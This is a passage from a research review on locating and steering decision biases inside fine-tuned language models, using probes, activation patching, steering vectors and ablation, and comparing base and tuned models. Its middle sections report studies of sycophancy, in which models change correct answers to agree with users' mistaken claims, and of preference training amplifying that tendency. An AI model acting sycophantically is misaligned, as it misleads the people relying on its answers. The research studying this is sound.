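# Locating and steering decision-bias mechanisms inside fine-tuned language models

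## How a decision bias can be located and changed inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Companies turn these networks into assistants, which people ask to judge how likely a diagnosis is, which of two products is better, or whether an argument is sound. A decision bias is a systematic change in the model's choice caused by something that should not affect it. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number earlier in the prompt shifts the model's estimate towards that number. In other cases, the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one because of a user's mistaken opinion, or reverses a recommendation when the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain. Assistants can show these biases more strongly than the models their developers started from.

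Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network as well as its answers. Researchers can use its methods to investigate whether an identifiable part of a model carries a given bias, and how changing that part affects the model's other abilities. Most of this work uses models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, because researchers must read and overwrite the network's internal numbers while it runs.

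### Measuring a bias with paired prompts

To detect a bias, a researcher needs two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant element, called the trigger. If a model puts the chance of a disease at 40 per cent after a prompt that mentions the number 80, that answer alone doesn't show a bias, because the model might have given 40 anyway. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method in a benchmark of four families of bias. It presents each item to the model once with the trigger and once without, and measures the bias as the difference between the two responses.

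Experiments inside the model need a finer measure than the final choice, because an internal change can push an answer a long way towards the other option without flipping it. The usual measure starts from the logit, the model's raw score for a possible next token before it turns scores into probabilities. For two options A and B the logit difference is

m = logit(A) − logit(B).

If only these two options count, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), so that m = 0 means 50 per cent, m = 1 means 73 per cent and m = 2 means 88 per cent. The decision bias is then

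Δm = m(biased prompt) − m(neutral prompt),

where the biased prompt is the one that contains the trigger. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, use exactly this form, with the correct answer as A and the option matching the irrelevant number as B.

Testing whether fine-tuning amplifies a bias requires comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good responses, until the model reliably responds to requests. In training on human preferences, people compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of response more probable. The best-known version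 is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning covers all of this later training. It amplifies a bias when Δm, measured on the same pairs of prompts, has the same sign in both models but is further from zero in the fine-tuned model.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a small model common in these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the word "loss" near the start of a prompt can affect the computation at the end. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately. Both compute an update and add it to the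 vector that is already there:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final token's vector with one fixed vector for each possible next token, and the results are the logits. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the logit difference between two answers is therefore a dot product too, m = w · h, where w is the difference between the two answers' fixed vectors.

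Most methods below assume that a property of the prompt corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the projection of h onto that direction measures how strongly the property is present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the evidence supports this assumption for some properties, but that there are clear counterexamples, including properties that a model spreads over several interacting dimensions.

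### Reading a property from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations, the model's internal numbers at some layer, and predicts a label such as "this prompt contains the trigger":

p = σ(u · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The researcher fits u and b on labelled examples and then scores the probe on others. The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting at all:

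v = (mean of h over biased prompts) − (mean of h over neutral prompts).

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that activation differences within prompt pairs were similar in size across datasets, but their mean vectors had very different lengths because differences pointing in opposite directions cancel. A short mean vector can therefore mean that the prompts share no common direction.

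The logit lens applies the model's own final readout to an earlier layer,

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ,

where W_U is the matrix of fixed vectors for all tokens. Applied layer by layer, it traces the depth at which a preference for one answer appears. Early layers may organise information in a format that the final readout does not fit, so the results there are often noisy.

All three methods find information that is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) directly tested whether the information a probe finds affects the model's output. It used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few recurring components called features. It then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both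 lists flipped the output substantially more often than deleting the same number of random features, or of features that ranked high only on the probe list.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. For a component S,

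effect of S = m(normal run) − m(run with S overwritten).

In a bias experiment the two runs are the neutral and the biased prompt, and the patch traces only what differs between them.

The result of copying activations depends on the direction. Copying a component's activations from the neutral run into the biased run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the unbiased answer, while the reverse copy tests whether its neutral state is necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two small circuits in which these tests disagree. If the unbiased answer requires components A and B to both be in their neutral state, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring one brings back the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect. The result also depends on how the effect is measured. In experiments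 on the older model GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked considerably more important when the effect was measured as a change in probability than as a change in logit difference.

Patching every connection in a large model one at a time takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which m changes with each activation:

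effect ≈ (∂m/∂h) · (h_neutral − h_biased).

The estimate takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients. It treats the model as linear between the two prompts, so it can be wrong where components interact. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient at several points between the prompts.

The highest-scoring components and connections form a candidate circuit, a small part of the network that should reproduce the behaviour when the rest is neutralised. Its faithfulness is the share of the behavioural difference that it recovers:

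f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here m(N) is the value for the whole model on the neutral prompt, m(∅) is the value when every component takes its activations from the biased run, and m(C) is the value when only the circuit keeps its neutral activations. Owusu and colleagues score their anchoring circuits this way. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

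Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength and sign of the steering. Turner and colleagues introduced the technique in 2023 as activation addition, taking v from contrasting prompts. In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of opposed answers and called the method contrastive activation addition. The same α can have a small effect in one layer and a large one in another, because the scale of the residual stream varies between layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of h. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) measures steering as half the difference between the results with +α and −α, which cancels any effect common to both.

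Ablation removes a direction. For a vector v of length one,

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

which sets the component of h along v to zero and leaves the rest alone. Zero can be an unnatural value. If a component always sits near 5 and later layers depend on that, deletion does harm even though the component distinguishes nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) therefore replaces the component with its average over many prompts.

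### A model with two numbers

A toy model shows how these methods can disagree. Suppose the vector h just before the answer has two coordinates. The first represents the merits of option A, and the second represents whether the question is worded in terms of losses. A neutral prompt gives h = (1, 0), and a framed prompt, which states the same facts as losses, gives h = (1, 2).

Let the base model's readout be w = (1, 0). The logit difference is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for the neutral prompt and 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1 for the framed one, so the model chooses A with probability 73 per cent in both cases. The frame has no effect on the choice, even though a probe on the second coordinate separates the two prompts perfectly and the difference-of-means direction (0, 2) lies entirely along that coordinate.

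Now suppose fine-tuning changes only the readout, to w = (1, 0.5). The neutral prompt still gives 1. The framed prompt gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the probability of A rises to 88 per cent. Fine-tuning has created a bias without changing the representation. If the base readout had been (1, 0.1), the base model would have had a small bias of 0.2, and fine-tuning would have multiplied it by five. A researcher who compared only the activations of the two models would find no difference, and the probe would score the same on both. In a real network, w corresponds to all the layers after the point of measurement.

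*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes the base model's situation as a distinct regime, in which a concept is present but not aligned with the output. Difference-of-means steering fails in this regime. The paper also reports that the logit lens strongly predicts where steering takes effect. This fits the example, since the logit lens applies the model's readout and a probe does not use it.

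Ablation removes the bias from the fine-tuned model. With v = (0, 1), the framed vector becomes (1, 2) − 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0), the logit difference returns to 1 and both prompts give 73 per cent. But suppose the model also answers the question "Does this text mention a loss?" using the readout (−1, 1). Before the ablation, "yes" had a logit difference of −1 (27 per cent) on the neutral prompt and +1 (73 per cent) on the framed one. Afterwards it is −1 for both, so the model no longer detects that the framed text mentions a loss. Anything else stored in the second coordinate is also lost. Real models pack many features into overlapping directions, so, as *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points out, pushing along one feature's direction inevitably disturbs others.

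Steering behaves differently from ablation here. Subtracting (0, 2) from every prompt's vector changes the framed vector to (1, 0), with a logit difference of 1, and the neutral vector to (1, −2), with a logit difference of 0. The framed answer now looks right, at 73 per cent, but the neutral answer has fallen to 50 per cent, and Δm is still 1. Adding the same vector to both prompts cannot change the difference between them if everything downstream is linear. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so steering can narrow the gap, but researchers who steer only the biased prompts cannot tell whether the bias has shrunk or the answers have shifted generally.

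Replacing the second coordinate with its average over the two prompts, which is 1, gives (1, 1) and a probability of 82 per cent for both. This also removes the bias, but the two prompts now share an answer that differs from the original neutral one.

### Five tests

The claim that a direction or circuit carries an amplified bias contains several claims, and a result can support one of them without the others. Five tests separate them:

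1. Readability: the direction, or the circuit's activations, distinguish biased from neutral prompts that played no part in finding them.
2. Insertion: putting the direction or the circuit's biased activations into a neutral run produces the bias.
3. Removal: taking them out of a biased run reduces the bias.
4. Specificity: the intervention does more than the same intervention with random directions of equal size, and it spares unrelated abilities.
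5. Comparison: the direction or circuit, or its effect on the choice, differs between the base model and the fine-tuned model.

Readability is the easiest test to pass, including for the wrong reason. In a first experiment by Huang and colleagues, probes exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on held-out prompts, but they were detecting an instruction to think carefully that had been added to the start of the neutral prompts. In the redesigned pairs, both prompts had an instruction of the same form, one recommending the mental shortcut and the other warning against it, and accuracy still averaged 97.8 per cent. This is a better control, though a probe can still succeed by detecting what the instruction recommends, whether or not the model follows it. A further safeguard is to fit the same kind of probe to random labels, which shows how much of the score comes from the probe's own flexibility, and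 subtract its accuracy from the original probe's.

A direction that can be read from a model's activations may have no effect on the model's choices when inserted. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction that separated new prompts well, but inserting it did not change the median risk choice. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were in activation space and how well steering worked.

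Positive results also need careful interpretation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a check that kept the task the same but changed what the answer labels meant. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, so part of it was a push towards a particular label. The same problem could arise in experiments on biases in multiple-choice questions, and researchers can guard against it by rotating the options.

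*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subtler false positive, in which a patch along a direction changes the answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. In a three-coordinate example, the neutral prompt gives (1, 0, 0), the framed prompt gives (1, 2, 0), and the readout is (1, 0, 1). The second coordinate changes with the frame but does not affect the answer, and the third would affect the answer but never varies, so m = 1 for both prompts and the model has no framing bias. Copying the framed prompt's value along the diagonal between the second and third coordinates into the neutral run changes the vector to (1, 1, 1) and raises m to 2, so the patch creates a bias that the model never had. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies a stricter version of the test to models that control robots, comparing the model's output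 after steering with its output when the input itself changes. Likewise, an inserted bias should match the natural one in size on each prompt.

Removing the right component can have little visible effect, because some models contain backup heads that take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the visible change was only 30 per cent. A small effect therefore does not show that a component is unimportant. Even a large effect does not show how the model computes the bias. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found that deleting a positive-to-negative axis impaired the reading of sentiment in three models, while deleting random directions did not. The paper treats this result only as evidence about a direction, since it does not identify the circuit.

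A steering effect is specific if other disturbances of the same size don't produce it. Raj compared steering with three kinds of control at 109 settings across four models: random directions of equal length, directions computed from the same examples with the positive and negative labels shuffled, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated prompts by the same amount. Steering raised the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while the effect of all three controls was near zero. Huang and colleagues found that their learned directions reduced bias by 26 to 32 per cent, but this was only 1.6 per cent better than random directions, so most of the reduction is not evidence that the learned directions carry the bias.

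Outperforming random directions is also a fairly weak test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about one sixty-fourth with any given direction, so it seldom affects the readout. Directions taken from other tasks are a harder comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports a normalised effect of 0.824 for the intended direction in a Llama model and at most 0.085 for the comparison directions. In a Qwen model, the intended direction scored 0.544, above a random direction at 0.175 but below three directions from the structured comparison set, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The other half of the test is whether steering spares unrelated abilities, and the result depends on which abilities the researcher measures. Raj chose settings that kept losses small on three benchmarks and then found an average drop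 of about ten percentage points on a fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, although for most individual settings the drop was within the margin of error.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model tests whether a mechanism came from fine-tuning. A direction can pass the other four tests in an assistant even if it was just as active in the base model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) found that the direction for truthfulness was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, and interventions with it carried over from one model to the other. The direction for refusing requests differed, and the base model's version had limited effect in the fine-tuned model. A changed direction is weak evidence by itself that fine-tuning created a new mechanism, because directions can rotate during training. Barez and colleagues warn that current tools may report an old feature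 in a new place as a new feature.

In the two-number model, adding (0, 2) to the neutral prompt's vector changes the logit difference by 0 in the base model and by 1 in the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changed how the model uses the same representation. Fine-tuning could instead have left a readout of (1, 0.5) unchanged and moved the framed prompt's vector from (1, 2) to (1, 4), which would raise the bias from 1 to 2. A probe would separate the prompts in both models in either case. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by exchanging activations or whole layers between the models. If the fine-tuned model's activations were fed into the base model's later layers, they would still produce the larger bias in the second case but not in the first.

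## Whether fine-tuning creates decision biases or strengthens existing ones

Researchers who compare the internals of a base model and a fine-tuned model need a difference in behaviour to explain. Experiments on that difference have produced two explanations. The first is that fine-tuning creates the bias. The second is that pretraining creates a tendency that seldom affects the base model's answers, and fine-tuning makes it affect them more often.

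### Three biases before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested three biases that psychologists had already documented in people. One is the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option shifts choices between the original two. The neutral version of one item offers a phone at $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another at $350 with a rating of 60. The biased version adds a third phone that is worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality, but worse than the $130 phone only on price. Although nobody should buy the third phone, adding it tends to draw people towards the $350 one.

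The certainty effect is a preference for guaranteed outcomes over risky ones with a higher expected value. The neutral item is a choice between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The biased item is a choice between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000. The biased item multiplies both probabilities by four, so a consistent chooser would rank the options the same way in both items, but many people switch to the guaranteed $3,000.

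Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. If all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. A biased model accepts this argument but rejects the same one about invented things called "zint" and "thade".

The bias score is the share of biased prompts on which the model picks a target option, minus the share of neutral prompts on which it does. A model that picks the target 90 per cent of the time with the trigger and 70 per cent without it scores 0.20. For belief bias, the score measures how much more often the model judges an argument correctly when the plausibility of the conclusion points to the right answer than when the terms are invented. The scores from Itzhak and colleagues for three pairs of base and tuned models were:

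| Bias | GPT-3 davinci → davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper option | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
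| Decoy favouring the dearer option | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias rose in every pair, although the rise in the certainty effect from T5 to Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. An intermediate OpenAI model, trained with instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, which suggests that both kinds of training contributed. The decoy results are less consistent. The original davinci nearly always chose the last option. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly make that choice more common. Other researchers have since reported that chat tuning adds a preference for inaction and for answering "no".

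A bias score near zero in a base model is hard to interpret, because the model may not be answering the question at all. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities that base models gave to the possible answers instead of reading their generated text. Among the GPT models, accuracy on the logic items rose together with belief bias. The researchers also put a few unrelated questions and answers before each item to show the base models the format. Most base scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what its tuned version scored without examples. In that case, tuning may have done little more than teach the model to treat the prompt as a choice.

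### Swapping the instruction data

Two base models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases if the instruction data creates them, but should keep their own bias profiles, whatever the data, if pretraining determines them. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two open models with published instruction data. The models' existing tuned versions had moved in opposite directions on some biases. For example, belief bias on valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5.

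The researchers first measured chance variation by tuning each base model three times on its original data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the new weights. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Scores on 32 biases varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Averages over the three seeds correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Comparing one base model with one tuned model can therefore make chance variation look like an effect of tuning.

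In the second step, which they call cross-tuning, the researchers swapped the datasets. They tuned both base models on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, again with three seeds each. They then treated each model's 32 bias scores as a vector and tested whether the vectors grouped by base model or by dataset. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random labels. With scores for individual scenarios, it was 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for dataset, both significantly above chance. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned in full, without LoRA, also grouped by base model.

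The base model thus predicted the bias profile better than the dataset did, but even the larger silhouette scores indicate loose groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so their pretraining text may not explain the whole difference. More importantly, the experiment compares one instruction dataset with another rather than tuned models with untuned ones. If any instruction data would create a particular bias in any base model, that bias would not separate the groups in either comparison. Belief bias on invalid arguments may be an example, since it rose after tuning from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5. Itzhak and colleagues assume a "latent bias" in the base model in their causal diagram, but they did not look for it in the activations.

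A stage-by-stage study of OLMo-3-7B supports the view that pretraining and tuning contribute differently to biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly or number, and counted a bias when one answer made up more than 65 per cent of 30 samples. They then put the same question into 30 everyday scenarios. After instruction tuning, OLMo-3-7B showed a deep bias towards the monarch butterfly, choosing it every time when asked directly and in 93 per cent of the scenarios. Its bias towards the number 42 was shallow, since it chose 42 in 73 per cent of direct samples but only 13 per cent of scenarios.

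The base model had a shallow or deep bias on 17.8 per cent of 4,442 questions. This rose to 35.8 per cent after instruction tuning, 46.2 per cent after preference training and 51.5 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the growth was in shallow biases, which rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent, while deep ones rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 per cent. A favourite answer is not quite a decision bias, because nothing irrelevant triggers it, but shallow biases are closer to decision biases than deep ones are because they depend on wording that should not matter.

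### Biases that weakened

Tuning can also reduce one bias while adding another. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, two games in which each player's result depends on the other's choice. The prompt called the two actions A and B. The researchers varied the order of the labels, the payoffs attached to them, and whether each player was supposed to pursue its own gain or the common gain. Because they tried the payoffs both ways round, none of these changes should have made the models choose one letter more often overall.

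In the base version of Llama-3-8B, choices depended mainly on which label came first. In the instruction-tuned version, the biases were weaker on average, but the stated preferences influenced the choice of letter, which they had not done in the base version. Tuning seems to have created this bias, plausibly because it trains a model to respond to statements about what someone wants. However, this evidence comes from one pair of models, and the researchers compared the biases partly by statistical significance, which does not directly measure their size.

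Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, found errors that disappeared in later chat models. In one problem, a bat colony doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full on day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30. Davinci-003 gave the tempting answer to 80 per cent of such problems, ChatGPT-3.5 to 15 per cent and ChatGPT-4 to none. Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement, because ChatGPT-4 solved 88 per cent when told to answer without writing out its reasoning.

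Davinci-003 had already had instruction tuning and preference training, so these figures don't compare a base model with a tuned one. They do show that greater capability and different training can remove an error that earlier tuned models made. The smallest models in the series also seldom gave the tempting answer, because their answers were mostly evasive or wrong in other ways. Tempting errors became more common as the models became able to follow the question, then less common as they became able to solve it. If a base model and a tuned model are at different points on this curve, either one could show more bias.

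### How preference training can amplify sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how training amplifies sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of the answer the model would otherwise give. The account starts with the people who compare responses. When a user states a false belief, these raters may prefer an answer that agrees, because it seems more supportive or because they share the misconception.

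A reward model, a network that learns to score responses, then turns these comparisons into numbers. The usual method assumes

P(raters prefer the agreeing answer) = σ(r_agree − r_correct),

where r is the reward and σ is the same function as in the linear probe. If raters prefer agreement in 60 per cent of comparisons, the fitted gap in reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Finally, reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The ideal solution is

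π_new(y) = π_start(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where π(y) is the probability of response y, β is the strength of the optimisation and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), which here is 1.5^β. A model that originally agreed 20 per cent of the time would agree 27 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 65 per cent at β = 5. Strong optimisation can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a large change in behaviour.

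The starting model matters as much as the raters. At β = 5, a model that agreed 1 per cent of the time before preference training would agree only 7 per cent of the time afterwards, and one that never agreed would still never agree. In this idealised theory, preference training can only strengthen a tendency that the starting model already has, though that tendency may be too rare for a benchmark to detect. The starting model has usually been instruction-tuned already, so the tendency may come from that tuning rather than from pretraining.

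Agreeing answers can have a lower average reward even when raters prefer them in most pairs, because a few may lose their comparisons by very wide margins. Shapira and colleagues therefore measured the difference in average reward directly. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

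Agreeing responses won on only a minority of prompts, so the net effect of preference training has to be measured, and measurements at successive training stages disagree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open model families. In OLMo 3, instruction tuning added 8.0 percentage points to one measure of sycophancy, preference training added 2.2, and a later stage that rewards checkable answers added 11.7. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used a different measure and found that sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B more than doubled during preference training.

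Human raters can't be the main explanation for that increase in sycophancy, since most of OLMo 3's preference data pairs a "chosen" answer from a large model with a "rejected" one from a much smaller model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) could not locate a sycophantic signal in these answers, and filtering the data with a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data*, the ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates predicts how sycophantic the trained model becomes. The training rewards whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, apparently including a greater tendency to agree.

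Part of the disagreement may come from counting changed answers. Suppose a user's claim lowers the logit difference in favour of the correct answer by 1. A model that starts at 0.5 changes its answer, while one that starts at 3 does not, even though the claim moved both equally. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which covers 13 base and tuned checkpoints, argues that tuning changes the starting logit difference far more than it changes the shift caused by the claim. A higher rate of changed answers therefore does not prove that this shift, Δm, has grown.

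### Bias rates and longer reasoning

Large surveys confirm that tuned models remain biased, though their figures depend heavily on how answers are scored. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models on eight biases and found that between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of answers were consistent with the bias. Larger models tended to be less biased. More detailed prompts reduced most biases but not overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. Without a neutral version of each prompt for comparison, these rates don't show how many of the answers were caused by the part of the prompt meant to trigger the bias.

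*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) measured six biases in seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. It used paired prompts and a score from −1 to 1, which is positive when the trigger moves a model in the same direction as people. Anchoring scores were positive in every model, with a mean of 0.163. Framing scores were reliably negative, at −0.336, so the wording moved the models in the opposite direction to people, an effect that a test for only the human pattern would miss.

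The models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering had slightly larger biases than their counterparts without reasoning, by 0.031 on average, a difference well within chance. Bias also didn't reliably fall as the models used more reasoning tokens. Kraishan counted the tokens each model actually used instead of relying on the requested limits, because GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded it. Five items per bias is a small sample, and the study didn't test much longer reasoning, since no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item. The earlier games experiments also had mixed results, with step-by-step reasoning weakening the biases of three models and strengthening those of GPT-4-Turbo.

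### What each account predicts inside the model

If a bias comes from pretraining, the base model should already contain a direction for it, and tuning should make that direction more influential. If tuning creates the bias, the base model should have no such direction. Finding a direction for whether the user has stated an opinion would not settle the question, because any competent base model probably represents that fact, just as the two-number model represented the loss frame without using it. It would be more informative to find a direction that separates the prompts on which the tuned model gives in from those on which it keeps its answer.

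Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for this kind of direction in five model families. The seven biases they tested included those caused by a user's suggested answer, irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong labels. They sorted prompts by whether the cue had changed the tuned model's answer from right to wrong, ran the same prompts through the base model, and tested whether its activations distinguished the two groups. To control for question difficulty, they repeated the test without the cue and subtracted the result.

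Four of the five base models flipped on less than 4 per cent as many prompts as their tuned versions. Qwen was the exception, with about 5,580 flips in the base model and 3,680 in the tuned one. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter and generate some of the pretraining data, which may explain the difference. This also blurs the distinction between base and tuned models.

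In the other four base models, the cue-specific signal was weak. Gupta and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random flipped prompt above a random resisted one, where 0.5 is chance. The cue added 0.01 to 0.09 to AUROC in the base models, while the tuned models' directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. They describe this as a three- to fivefold amplification, but the ratio is rough because only the base figures exclude the effect of question difficulty. The base and tuned directions were also nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10.

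The result differs by bias. A user's suggested answer added 0.17 in the base models, which fits an existing tendency that tuning strengthened. The cues for five other biases added only 0.03 on average, which is closer to what we would expect if fine-tuning created the bias. In OLMo-2, which has intermediate versions available, most of the change came with instruction tuning, before any preference training. The share of known answers that a cue could flip rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent at that stage, and the directions already had a cosine of 0.83 with those of the final model.

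There is also evidence that decision biases originate before fine-tuning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that took directions for character traits, including sycophancy, from early in pretraining and found that they could still steer the finished assistants. So a direction can affect a tuned model even if it is not the one that tuning made influential.

Gupta and colleagues subtracted their directions from the tuned models' activations, which restored 7 to 20 per cent of the flipped answers, compared with under 5 per cent for random directions. The directions therefore affect the choice but account for only part of the bias. Qwen's was the only base model they tested this way, so the test doesn't show whether the same directions would influence the other base models. Researchers have tried a more direct test, exchanging parts between a base model and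 its tuned version, on the tendency to judge harmful side effects as intentional.

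## Judging harm as intentional: replacing one layer with the base model's

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a plan to raise profits after hearing that it will also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment, and the plan goes ahead and harms it. Of those who read this story, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "harm" changed to "help", and 77 per cent of them said that he did not help the environment intentionally. In both stories he foresaw the side effect and was indifferent to it.

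Philosophers and psychologists call this asymmetry the Knobe effect. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional and 92.5 per cent said the help was not intentional. The effect is a decision bias only if whether an outcome is good or bad should not affect whether someone brought it about intentionally, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think people also rely on beliefs about the chairman's attitudes, which could make the different answers reasonable. Removing the asymmetry from a language model is therefore not clearly a correction, but the asymmetry can still serve as a test case for locating a change made by fine-tuning.

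### The gap before and after fine-tuning

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave base and tuned models 80 short scenarios, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one of them, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths. The researchers sampled 283 ratings of each scenario from each model, varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. They then calculated

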